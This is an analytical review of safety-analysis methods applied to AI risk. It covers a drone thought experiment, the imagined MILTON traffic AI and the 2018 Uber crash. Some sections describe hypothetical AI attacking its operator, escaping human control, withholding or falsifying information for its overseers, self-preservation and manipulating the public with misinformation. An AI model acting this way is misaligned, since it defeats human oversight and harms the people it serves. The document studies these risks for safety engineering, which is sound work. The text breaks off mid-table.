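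According to Salmon and colleagues, existing processes for designing defence equipment can manage most of the performance risks, but goal alignment and super-intelligence risks are new to conventional safety management. That is perhaps too strong for goal alignment. Safety managers have often dealt with people who sacrificed safety to meet a target, though they are much less familiar with a goal that went wrong in training.

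The study proposes controls on the developers, within the AI itself, and in the wider sociotechnical system. The group's project page, UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, gives examples. Controls within the AI include morals, decision rules and "common sense", and those in the wider system include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and maintenance. The group has funding for a three-year project to design and test all three kinds of control.

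An organization can use these groups to see where it can place a control, but not which failure the control would prevent. A decision rule inside the AI may do little against a wrongly learned goal, just as the written instruction did little for the language model Gopher. A control on developers could instead require them to vary the training settings, which worked in CoinRun.

### The drone that attacked its operator

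A thought experiment about a drone and its operator makes a good test of the abstraction hierarchy. No such drone or simulation existed. Kilian (2024) traces the story to a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in May 2023, where a US Air Force colonel described a drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

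The Society's published highlights presented this as a simulated test. Willison (2023) quotes them with an update explaining that it was a thought experiment designed to illustrate how such systems could go wrong. *Air Force denies AI “killed” operators in simulation*, on Digby's Blog, quotes a press report in which an Air Force spokesperson said that the service had run no such simulation and that the colonel had meant the remarks to be anecdotal. The story is therefore not evidence of how AI systems behave, but analysts can still use it to test whether a diagram would reveal such a danger if it were real.

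An analyst might draw the following hierarchy for the drone. It is an illustration and does not come from the aircraft studies.

| Level | Possible nodes |
|---|---|
| Purposes and constraints | Suppress enemy air defences; stay under human command |
| Values and priority measures | Missile sites destroyed; strikes made only with permission; safety of friendly forces |
| Functions | Find sites; obtain permission; strike |
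| Processes | Sensing; radio contact; weapon delivery |
| Physical objects | Sensors; radio; weapons; operator's control station |

The hierarchy lists the values that the drone sacrifices, permission and the safety of friendly forces, alongside the number of sites destroyed. A reader can see that attacking the operator would improve the last value and worsen the other two. But the right values are easy to list after hearing the story. For example, the table leaves out the people downstream of a dam that the drone might damage on its way to a site.

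Breaking the nodes works less well, because the analyst finds the right harms but protects against the wrong causes. Suppose the analyst breaks "obtain permission". The risk is that the drone strikes without approval, and the links lead down to the radio and the control station. The analyst will probably think of jamming or a power cut, and recommend that the drone hold its fire whenever it loses contact. In the story, the radio works, and the trouble begins because the drone receives a refusal. Breaking "safety of friendly forces" similarly suggests a drone that mistakes its own side for the enemy, which better sensors would help to prevent, but the drone in the story makes no such mistake.

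The links have a related weakness. In the table, the weapons serve "strike", and "strike" serves "missile sites destroyed". The drone finds another route by using its weapons to remove the operator, which stops the refusals and lets it destroy more sites. This is also a valid chain of means and ends, and an analyst could add it to the drawing, but it will normally be missing because analysts draw the means that designers intend. The drawing also cannot show a trade-off between values, because each link records only that one node helps to achieve another, not that more of one value means less of another.

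A step in the level crossing procedure could help. After following the existing links, the analyst also explored new ones between functions and physical objects. For an optimizing AI, an analyst could use this step to ask how each object could raise each value, including in ways nobody would want. Asking this about the weapons and the number of sites destroyed leads fairly quickly to the possibility of attacking the operator. It also leads to the radio, because a drone forbidden to attack its operator could destroy the equipment that carries the operator's refusals.

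The lower levels also show a weakness in the story. Attacking the operator and attacking a missile site both depend on weapon delivery. If the weapons physically cannot fire without permission, the drone cannot attack the operator, and if they can fire without it, the drone could ignore the refusal and strike the site. Attacking the operator makes sense only if the drone loses points for disobeying a refusal but loses none, or fewer, for preventing one. A weapons lock that only the operator's approval releases would stop this particular attack whatever the drone had learned, and the hierarchy is useful for finding physical controls of this kind.

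The abstraction hierarchy doesn't help analysts find out what the drone has learned. Salmon and colleagues count it as a strength that the hierarchy describes the work regardless of who does it, which keeps analysts from blaming the operator out of habit. But a learned goal belongs to a particular actor, so the hierarchy would be the same for a drone that had learned to respect refusals and one that had learned to get rid of them.

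It would also be the same whether the fault lay in the objective or in the training. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, a post on an aviation blog, explains the story in terms of points: if the drone earns them only for destroying sites, the person who forbids a strike is in its way. That would be a specification failure, and the designers would need to change the scoring. But suppose the scoring did penalize harm to friendly forces, and the drone could never reach the operator during training. A drone whose goals included the operator's safety would then have earned the same points as one whose goals did not. If training produced the second drone, this would be goal misgeneralization. The designers could leave the scoring alone, but they would need to add training missions in which the drone could attack the operator and lost points for doing so.

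## An imagined AI road manager analysed by information flow

EAST networks show the actors in a system, which an abstraction hierarchy does not. McLean and colleagues studied an AI road manager by drawing it as one agent among drivers, police, insurers and governments, then used broken-links analysis to look for risks. The paper is free to read and gives connection scores for every agent, so readers can redo some of its arithmetic.

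### MILTON and its three networks

The imagined AI is the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, or MILTON. It starts work around 2050 in one Australian state, whose government owns it. MILTON directs self-driving vehicles, electronic signs, road infrastructure and surveillance systems, on roads where some people still drive themselves. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. Its stated goals are safety (accidents and injuries to all road users), efficiency (congestion, journey times and freight), the environment (mostly emissions and pollution) and the economy (a cheaper transport system and economic growth).

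After the online workshops that produced MILTON's abstraction hierarchy, six of the eight researchers met in person for two days to build the networks from that hierarchy. They also drew on a STAMP diagram of who controls what in Australia's current road system and research on vehicle technology and AGI. The other two researchers reviewed the networks, and the six revised them until they agreed.

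The task network divides 37 smaller tasks among five broad ones: operating the road system, monitoring it, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and managing public relations. Of these five, people monitor only the management of the AGI. The analysts linked two tasks if they happen together or if one follows, affects or depends on the other. The social network has 33 agents, including MILTON, cyclists, cameras, phone apps and the state government. The information network has 41 pieces of information, including crash data, complaints and MILTON's "imagination", meaning its simulations of different courses of action.

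Density is the share of possible links that exist. A link has a direction, so among *n* nodes each can have a link to *n* − 1 others, and

density = number of links ÷ *n*(*n* − 1).

Five tasks allow 5 × 4 = 20 links. The analysts drew 15 of them, which gives 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

| Network | Nodes | Possible links | Links reported | Density reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
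| Agents | 33 | 1,056 | 546 | 0.51 |
| Information | 41 | 1,640 | 433 | 0.27 |

The figure of 433 links in the last row looks like a typing error. The published scores for the 41 pieces of information add up to 443 links, which gives the reported 0.27, whereas 433 would give 0.26.

McLean and colleagues take the task network's density as a sign of tight coupling, in which poor work on one task would harm the others. Road management may be tightly coupled, but a network of five nodes is weak evidence for it, because tasks as broad as "road system monitoring" and "road system operations" are almost certain to affect each other. If the analysts had linked the 37 smaller tasks instead, the density could have been much lower for the same system.

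### What the centrality scores mean

An agent's out-degree centrality is the share of other agents it sends information to, and its in-degree centrality is the share it receives information from. Personal apps score highest on both, sending information to 27 of the 32 other agents (0.84) and receiving it from 30 (0.93).

Closeness centrality is higher when an agent can reach the others in fewer steps. The usual formula divides the number of other agents by the total number of steps needed to reach them. MILTON, for example, sends information directly to 19 agents. If it reaches the remaining 13 in two steps each, the total is 19 + 26 = 45 steps, and 32 ÷ 45 = 0.71, which is the published score. Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others.

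McLean and colleagues counted an agent as prominent on a measure if it scored more than one standard deviation above the average. By this rule, the key agents are personal apps and police, which pass the threshold on all four measures, and social media, which passes it on all but in-degree. This means that many of the shortest routes for information run through people's phones, and that the police both collect and pass on a lot of information.

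The calculation behind these scores gives the same weight to a link that carries orders to a fleet of vehicles as to one that carries a complaint, so the scores do not measure authority. MILTON runs the roads but passes none of the thresholds, and it receives information from only 12 agents, compared with an average of nearly 18.

The low scores, which the threshold does not highlight, may matter more when an AI has learned the wrong goal. MILTON's human controllers receive information from nine agents, and only three of the 33 agents have fewer sources. One of those three is the group that maintains the AGI, which has five. Insurers have 27. If MILTON began to pursue a goal its designers never intended, insurers might see signs of it in their claims well before the controllers did. McLean and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their figures support it, and a designer could respond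 by giving the controllers more sources.

### The social network has too many links

According to the paper, the social network includes only the interactions between MILTON and other agents. With 32 other agents and two directions, such a network could have at most 64 links, yet the paper reports 546. Converting the published out-degree scores back into numbers of links gives a total of 584 links, not 546, and the in-degree scores give the same total. MILTON accounts for just 31 of these 584 links, 19 outgoing and 12 incoming.

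The researchers probably drew a full network, calculated the scores from it, and then broke only the links to or from MILTON. Every agent-to-agent risk printed in the paper involves one of these links. If the network contained only MILTON's links, the police could send information to at most one other agent and would score 0.03 instead of 0.81. The gap between 546 and 584 remains unexplained, though one figure may come from an earlier draft of the network.

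This affects the paper's comparison with *Using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) broken-links approach*, in which Lane, Salmon and colleagues analysed an anonymous online market for drugs and stolen identities to find where it was vulnerable to disruption. The social networks in that study had 12 or 13 agents and densities between 0.20 and 0.26. McLean and colleagues point out that density usually falls as a network grows, so 0.51 among 33 agents is notably high. But 64 links among 33 agents would give a density of only 0.06, so the claim holds only for the full network. Even then, the two studies' densities depend on how readily each team drew a link, and nobody could observe MILTON's communications to check.

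It also limits what the risk analysis covers. If the researchers broke only MILTON's 31 links, they tested no failure between the police and the insurers, or between drivers and their apps. The paper acknowledges that the analysis missed further risks by leaving out interactions between other agents. Leaving them out had a practical reason, because the agent-to-agent analysis produced about seven risks per link, and at that rate the full network would have produced more than 4,000.

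### From broken links to 363 risks

A link shows that two tasks or agents communicate, but an analyst who wants to break the link also needs to know what information it carries. Four of the researchers therefore combined the information network with each of the other two networks. They entered the resulting composite networks in a spreadsheet listing the information that should pass along each link. For instance, MILTON's link to the state government carries crash and injury data, environmental data and financial data.

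McLean then worked through the spreadsheet, writing down what would happen if each piece of information failed to arrive. Salmon checked the entries, the two settled disagreements by discussion, and the other authors reviewed the result. "Breaking a link" therefore mostly means withholding one item at a time, so a single link can produce many risks. The 15 task links produced 141 risks and the links between agents produced 222, for a total of 363.

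Every entry describes information that does not pass from one part of the system to another, and what happens as a result. If crash data does not reach vehicle manufacturers, they fail to improve protection for people inside the car. If traffic status does not reach MILTON, the roads become congested. If financial data does not reach the public, road users come to distrust MILTON.

King, another author, sorted the entries by the stated goal they threatened and added categories for those that fitted none of the four goals. McLean checked the sorting. An entry could belong to several categories, so the columns below add up to more than the number of risks.

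| Category | From task links | From links between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 |
| Self-preservation of MILTON | 1 | 2 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 |
| Design | none reported | 26 |
| Number of risks | 141 | 222 |

Unlike the level crossing study, this one did not rate the risks for probability or seriousness, so the table does not show which are most dangerous. The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided the information. Traffic status, road conditions, hazards and incidents are separate items, each of which can go missing on many links, whereas "environmental data" is a single item. That may explain almost all of the difference between the 183 safety risks and the 21 environmental risks.

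McLean and colleagues describe the risks' effect on MILTON's ability to learn and improve as a core finding. King also coded whether each risk would hold back improvement in MILTON, in the road system, or in both. All 141 task risks fell into one of these groups, as did 221 of the 222 other risks. Because the code applies to nearly every risk, it cannot separate one from another. The result was also almost certain, since a system that learns from information will learn less when information is missing. McLean and colleagues partly acknowledge that this may seem obvious.

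Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. The researchers say that no such road manager is under development, so there are no experts on one. They add that the team includes developers of EAST and people with long experience in road safety. This is fair, but outside specialists in machine learning could still have questioned how MILTON would acquire its goals.

McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, gave broken-links analysis, STPA and two other methods to four analysts, one each, and compared their results with a benchmark analysis of the same imaginary workplace. STPA did best overall, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. With only one analyst per method, though, the differences in results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. Hulme,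 McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Systems thinking-based risk assessment methods applied to sports performance*, applied broken-links analysis, STPA and a third method to an elite women's cycling team, and each method produced a different number and mix of risks. Another team or method would therefore probably not reproduce the list of 363 risks.

### A wrong goal recorded as a missing message

One entry comes close to goal misgeneralization. In it, MILTON's objective functions, the formulas that define what it should maximize or minimize, do not pass from the task of managing the AGI to the task of operating it. As a result, MILTON "may choose to perform its own functions" and may escape its operators' control to achieve its own goals.

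The entry has the right outcome for goal misgeneralization, a capable AI pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, but the wrong cause. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right even though it received its full reward. If an analyst drew CoinRun as a network, breaking the link that carries the reward would stop the agent from learning anything useful, and breaking the link that carries the picture would stop it from seeing the coin. Neither break would produce an agent that skilfully runs past the coin, because the agent learned to do that with every link intact.

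Broken-links analysis can record a wrong goal only as a missing message. Stanton and Harvey introduced the method in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* as an alternative to lists of human errors, on the premise that most accidents, if not all, result at least partly from a failure to communicate information. One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose bridge crew did not learn the state of the bow doors before the ship left harbour. Rasmussen attributed the same disaster to local optimization. Both explanations can be true of the ferry, but only Rasmussen's has an obvious counterpart in an AI that has learned the wrong goal, because there may be no undelivered message to find.

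Misidentifying the cause of a failure leads to the wrong control. Stanton and Harvey add a remedy to each entry in their tables, usually that somebody must send the missing information or use it. For example, if pilots do not know the boundaries for flight operations and risk reporting, someone must make those boundaries clear to them. For MILTON, the equivalent remedy would be to make sure that it receives its objective functions, perhaps by checking that the file arrived complete. The developers of a misgeneralizing system would pass that check. A traffic AI could have a complete copy of an objective that covers both drivers and pedestrians, and still have learned to keep cars moving at the expense of people waiting to cross.

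Timing makes the entry even harder to interpret. A system that has finished training acts on what it has learned, whether or not anyone keeps sending it the objective. McLean and colleagues imagine that MILTON keeps learning while it operates, so a lost objective could do harm over time, but their networks show MILTON in operation, not its earlier training. The 41 pieces of information include the objective functions, the computer code and the design requirements, but not the goal that MILTON has learned or the range of situations in which it learned that goal.

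If "not transferred" included what happened in CoinRun, the term would cover two different failures, one where information never reached the agent and one where the agent learned the wrong thing from it. An engineer would need to know which had happened before trying to fix it. A defender of the method might still use the term for CoinRun, and so count goal misgeneralization under the MILTON entry, because the objective never made its way from the reward into the agent's behaviour. The remedies that McLean and colleagues suggest for poor learning show how easily the two failures can be confused. They recommend complete, diverse and high-quality training data. CoinRun's training had no data missing, but it never varied the coin's position.

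The information network could have prompted the right discussion. In the published scores, the objective functions feed into 20 of the other 40 pieces of information, but only two feed into them. The researchers evidently recognized that much depends on MILTON's goal, yet they drew very little that could change it. Complaints show the opposite pattern, since 14 pieces of information lead to them and they lead to only one. This matters because people who lose something that MILTON's objectives leave out would presumably complain, which makes complaints one of the few ways designers might hear about an unstated value.

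### Warnings from the AI to its controllers

The strongest case for broken-links analysis comes from the messages MILTON sends to the people who oversee it. Among the printed examples of MILTON escaping human control, five concern these links. MILTON may fail to pass on its behaviour, plans, explanations, imagined scenarios or awareness of the situation. In each case the controllers lose a means of comparing what MILTON is doing with what they want. According to the entry on imagined scenarios, for instance, they could not control MILTON if its plans were harmful to road users.

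These entries are useful regardless of how the wrong goal arose. A controller who sees a plan to close a hospital road can object without knowing whether the objective was badly written or badly learned. McLean and colleagues regard it as a critical design requirement that such a system display its knowledge, simulations and intentions to people. An organization could start building this display before anyone had solved the training problem. The analysis also lists the information channels to protect.

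The protection has limits that the entries do not show. A plan can look sound to the controllers even when the AI has the wrong goal. In CoinRun's training levels, for instance, a planned route would have looked much the same for either goal. The controllers need to see plans for situations in which the intended goal and the suspected one lead to different actions, and somebody has to think of those situations first.

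An explanation can also arrive and be false. One entry lists MILTON becoming dishonest with its controllers as a possible result of the explanation not arriving, but a false explanation that did arrive would count as a working link. According to the paper's discussion section, MILTON could withhold information "intentionally or unintentionally". The right control depends on which it is. A second cable protects against a broken one, but not against an AI that sends the same misleading account down both. Checking MILTON's account of the roads against figures from hospitals or insurers would help more, but that needs links between the controllers and other agents, which the risk analysis apparently left out.

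Stanton and Harvey's original case offers another defence, because it does include harm from a system that works as ordered. The British Royal Navy used Hawk jets to imitate sea-skimming missiles so that frigate crews could practise defending themselves. The Hawks had no radar altimeter to measure their height over water accurately, and one struck the sea in 2000. The Navy raised the minimum height, then raised it again when less experienced pilots joined. Stanton and Harvey drew seven agents with 19 links and ten tasks with 12 links, and found 137 risks by breaking these links. They observed that flying higher made the pilots safer but gave the frigate crews less realistic training, which increased the crews' own risk.

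The pilots in that case received the new height and kept to it, so no message went missing, but a gain in one value caused a loss in another. According to the relevant entry, the altitude "does not adequately simulate" a missile attack. This extends the idea of a broken link to information that arrives but is no longer good enough. Analysts of MILTON could extend it in the same way and compare entries to find where serving one goal harms another.

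But breaking the links probably didn't reveal this trade-off. Stanton and Harvey based their networks on interviews with a serving officer who knew the case, and their introductory AcciMap of the case already includes the possible harm to training. Breaking the links is still somewhat useful because it puts the two effects in one table, where a reader can compare them. MILTON has no equivalent of that officer, because nobody has yet worked with it and seen one value give way to another.

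### Dangers that come from the discussion and not the procedure

Some of the most striking dangers in the MILTON paper appear only in its discussion section. McLean and colleagues note that MILTON has no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, and would have to influence them through apps, media and social media. It might therefore use misinformation to get fallible human drivers off the road. They add that it could lobby governments, influence insurers to raise premiums, or make the roads harder to use for anyone without a connected vehicle.

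This reasoning uses the networks, since the high scores of apps and social media suggested the route, but not the broken links. Manipulation requires the apps to work and the messages to arrive, so the researchers found the danger by imagining what a determined optimizer could do with an intact network. That is nearer to agentic optimization than anything in the 363 entries. It also depends entirely on the analyst's imagination, because no step in the procedure requires this kind of reasoning.

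McLean and colleagues also note that MILTON might discard some of its 37 competing tasks or merge them into combinations that make no sense to people. They suggest minimum and maximum priority levels, or rules for making trade-offs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimizer drives whatever its goal omits to the lowest possible level. A minimum would prevent this kind of loss, but only for tasks that somebody has listed.

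The discussion does not separate the goal MILTON was given from the goal it learned. The campaign against human drivers could serve the safety goal that the government gave MILTON. That would make it a specification failure, because the objective rewards fewer crashes but leaves out people's interest in accurate information and in choosing how to travel. Yet the same passage ends by predicting that MILTON will probably put its "self-generated goals" first. The paper supports that idea mainly with philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will develop subgoals such as gaining resources and avoiding deactivation. That argument concerns the means an agent adopts for whatever goal it has, and does not explain how training could produce the wrong goal.

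The analysis of public relations has a similar gap. McLean and colleagues count 73 risks that could damage MILTON's public relations, and warn that distrust might lead to its removal. Removing MILTON would be a loss if it had the right goals, but if it had learned the wrong ones, the public's ability to have it removed would be among the better safeguards. An AI that excelled at managing public opinion would weaken that safeguard. Whether an entry describes a risk or a protection therefore depends on the learned goal, which the networks do not include.

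McLean and colleagues give the clearest case of a sacrificed value in a single sentence. They expect that MILTON, as it learns more, will come to understand that the road system kills and injures too many people, costs too much and harms the environment, and will recommend eliminating it entirely. People have roads to get to places, and none of the four goals quite covers this, although economic growth and freight come close. A MILTON that made this recommendation would be pursuing goals it had been given, but not the value that made people want a road manager. Better information would make the recommendation more likely, since MILTON would base it on accurate figures for deaths, costs and emissions.

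## The 2018 Uber crash mapped across the levels of society

In 2018, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the imagined aircraft and road manager, this car was real, and researchers could study a second-by-second record of what it detected, along with company decisions that investigators could trace. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system. Uber was testing it on public roads, with one employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

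At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, the car struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. She died at the scene. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes this as the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle.

### What the investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent new ones and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence of events from the car's data.

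| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
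| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognizes an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car starts to slow gently |

Herzberg was walking across the road, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept a label long enough to detect movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

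The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the last two rows of the table. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path or waited for the operator to take over. After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within both limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. Taken literally, these rules would rarely allow hard braking, because a collision that already required braking beyond the limits would require even more a second later, unless the obstacle moved away or the detection was false.

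The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to lose attention while watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

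Uber had cameras filming its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. Fortune (2019) reports that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Arizona did not review a company's safety plans before it allowed testing, and the federal government left safety self-assessments voluntary.

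### The AcciMap of the crash

An AcciMap places everyone who contributed to an accident on the risk management hierarchy, whereas a finding of probable cause puts one person first. The analyst first draws an actor map of the people, organizations and objects that could have influenced the event. The analyst then asks how each contributed, by acting or failing to act, enters each answer as a box at the right level of the hierarchy, and links the boxes. Finally, the analyst looks for a remedy at every level.

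In 2019, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues mapped the Tempe crash across the levels of society in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, as part of a project to choose a method for a possible British road collision investigation branch. They used eight levels instead of the usual six, adding international influences and national committees at the top. Their actor map has 19 actors, and the AcciMap has 39 decisions, actions and events. The table below gives a selection.

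| Level | Actors | Examples of contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| International influences | International Organization for Standardization | No technical standard |
| National committees | Society of Automotive Engineers | No technical standards |
| Federal and state government | US, California and Arizona governments | Arizona's governor encourages testing |
| Regulatory bodies and associations | California and Arizona regulators | California revokes Uber's vehicle registrations |
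| Company management and local government | Uber, Volvo, urban planners | Uber moves its testing to Arizona |
| Technical and operational management | Uber's engineers | Volvo's own emergency braking disabled; eight-hour shifts with one driver |
| Driving processes | Driver, pedestrian | Driver watches a show; pedestrian crosses away from the crossing |
| Equipment and environment | Car, bicycle, road, median, junction, signs | Volvo's braking cannot respond; a brick path on the median looks like a crossing |

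One line of influence starts with California wanting Uber to obtain test permits, which Uber argued it did not need because a driver was present. When California revoked the cars' registrations, Arizona's governor invited the company to test there, probably to promote economic growth. This did not make a crash certain, but it put the cars in a state with little oversight. Stanton and colleagues derived 21 possible recommendations from the map, from new international standards for on-road testing down to putting phones in the glovebox.

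In Tempe, much of the information that should have gone back up the hierarchy did not get far. Operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and were trained to watch for them, yet the software remained poor at handling them. According to press reports that Macrae cites, staff had no authority to halt testing, and several serious near misses were not reviewed for days. Because the arrows in an AcciMap represent influences that occurred, the map can show missing information like this only if the analyst adds a box for it.

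Stanton and colleagues worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, and the final report contradicts their account in places. They describe the road as unlit, but the NTSB found street lighting. They say the car identified the pedestrian on its third attempt and called for emergency braking, which failed because engineers had disabled Volvo's system. The final report shows that Uber's own software was also designed to delay its response by one second. This delay, perhaps the most revealing design choice, is missing from their map.

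The researchers also analysed the crash with seven other methods, including fault trees, STAMP–CAST (the version of STAMP for analysing accidents) and a variant of EAST that looks for broken nodes instead of broken links. Stanton (2019) reports in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a guide for policymakers, that the EAST variant identified 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 agents as underperforming.

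AcciMap performed best overall. Only AcciMap and STAMP–CAST covered all six of the usual levels, and only AcciMap covered six of Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen, while most of the other methods covered five. The experts also rated AcciMap quick to apply, easy to learn and simple to interpret. But they were rating methods they had just applied, and two of the four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap. They also rated the evidence for AcciMap's reliability and validity as no better than medium.

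### Would another analyst draw the same map?

Researchers from largely the same group later tested that evidence using the same crash. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, recruited people who worked in safety or human factors. Of the 43 who attended a one-day workshop in October 2020, 30 returned four weeks later and supplied complete results both times. They practised each method on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, then had an hour to apply it to the Uber crash, working alone. For the AcciMap, the researchers gave them a list of 37 contributing factors. Participants placed each factor on one of eight levels, then drew links between the factors.

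The main measure is the hit rate. If *H* is the number of entries that two analyses share and *M* is the number that appear only in the second, the hit rate is *H* ÷ (*H* + *M*). The study treats anything above 0.8 as acceptable. It also reports a correlation that takes in false alarms (*FA*), which appear only in the first analysis, and correct rejections (*CR*), which appear in neither:

(*H* × *CR* − *FA* × *M*) ÷ √[(*H* + *FA*)(*H* + *M*)(*CR* + *FA*)(*CR* + *M*)].

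A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. The researchers compared all 30 participants with their own earlier work, and ten of the more experienced ones with each other. The first column shows average scores, and the second shows medians.

| Measure | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap, placing factors on levels (hit rate) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
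| AcciMap, drawing links (hit rate) | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| AcciMap overall (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP–CAST overall (correlation) | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Only about a third of the links in an analyst's second map had appeared in their first, and different analysts agreed on even fewer. Analysts using STAMP–CAST agreed with each other clearly more, but their task was different. They received a finished control diagram and 17 factors, and sorted the factors into types of failure instead of drawing links.

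Reliability is whether analysts agree with each other, and validity is whether their analyses are correct. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) tested validity by the same procedure, using an expert analysis as the standard. The three methods performed about equally, and none reached a satisfactory level. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes the correlations with the expert analysis as weak to moderate.

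The same paper reviews two smaller studies with similar results. When four analysts independently mapped the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, the causes in their AcciMaps overlapped by 38%, compared with 65% for STAMP–CAST. In the other study, three teams mapped one healthcare incident and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed less about the organizations than about the people at the scene, which is a problem for AcciMap because the upper levels are the main reason for using it.

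The tests were perhaps too hard in some ways, since an hour is short for an accident analysis and only eight of the 30 participants rated their knowledge of AcciMap as medium or high. But participants had an easier task than real analysts, who have to find the contributing factors themselves. Neither study shows whether an AcciMap helps analysts find a factor that isn't already listed, such as an unstated value or a wrongly learned goal.

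### Braking hard or driving smoothly

The one-second delay was a trade-off. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a danger that did not exist. This was a reasonable worry. Macrae cites press reports that human operators had to intervene every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, and that a car's frequent braking and swerving had given one operator a mild concussion. Unnecessary hard braking can also surprise the driver behind.

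The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much Uber's rules worsened the crash. When the system recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from speed *u* to speed *v* according to *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*. For braking at 7 m/s², this gives *v*² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 64, so the car would have reached Herzberg at about 8 m/s, or 18 mph.

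| What the car does from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| Waits a second, then slows gently, as happened | 39 mph |
| Brakes at once, within both of Uber's limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| Brakes at once at 7 m/s², with no limit on how fast braking builds up | About 18 mph |
| Brakes at once as hard as the road surface allowed, about 9 m/s² | Stops about 1 m short |

The last two rows are best cases because they assume the brakes respond instantly. Even so, the limits on harsh braking seem to have mattered more than the delay, and better recognition would have mattered most. According to Fortune, Uber said its later software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

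The rule for unavoidable collisions is the clearest case of a missing value. The software could brake hard to prevent a crash but not to make one less severe, so it gave no weight to lowering the impact speed. The system reported no faults during the trip and followed this rule as its designers intended. Under the definitions used for AI systems, this is closer to specification failure than to goal misgeneralization. After the crash, Uber changed the rule so that the car would also brake to reduce the force of an impact.

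The people who chose these trade-offs were not all software developers. According to the press reports in Macrae's account, Uber introduced "rider-experience metrics" in November 2017 that allowed at most one bad experience per ride. A few days later, it removed emergency braking and swerving, but soon restored swerving. Uber's leaders were reportedly keen to impress a new chief executive, who was considering whether to close the self-driving unit. An AcciMap can place the rider-experience target at the level of company management, the rule against emergency braking at the level of the engineers, and the car's failure to brake at the bottom, with arrows between them.

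The arrows would still need evidence. Uber justified the change to the braking on safety grounds, and investigators heard about false alarms, not passengers' comfort. Accounts also differ on why Uber disabled Volvo's own emergency braking. Stanton and colleagues write that the engineers wanted to avoid an erratic ride, but Streetsblog USA reports Uber's explanation that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Volvo's system was incompatible with Uber's. An arrow from "smooth ride" to "Volvo's braking disabled" fits only the first account.

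Stanton's guide notes a related limit, that AcciMap highlights decisions rather than the factors that influenced them. The published map has a box for the decision to disable Volvo's system, but the format doesn't prompt analysts to record what the engineers gained or gave up by disabling it.

### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae used a different method to look for those influences, coding 48 public documents on the crash, including NTSB files, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism. Macrae repeatedly compared the coded passages and identified 24 patterns of failure in five groups.

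| Source of risk | What it covers | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
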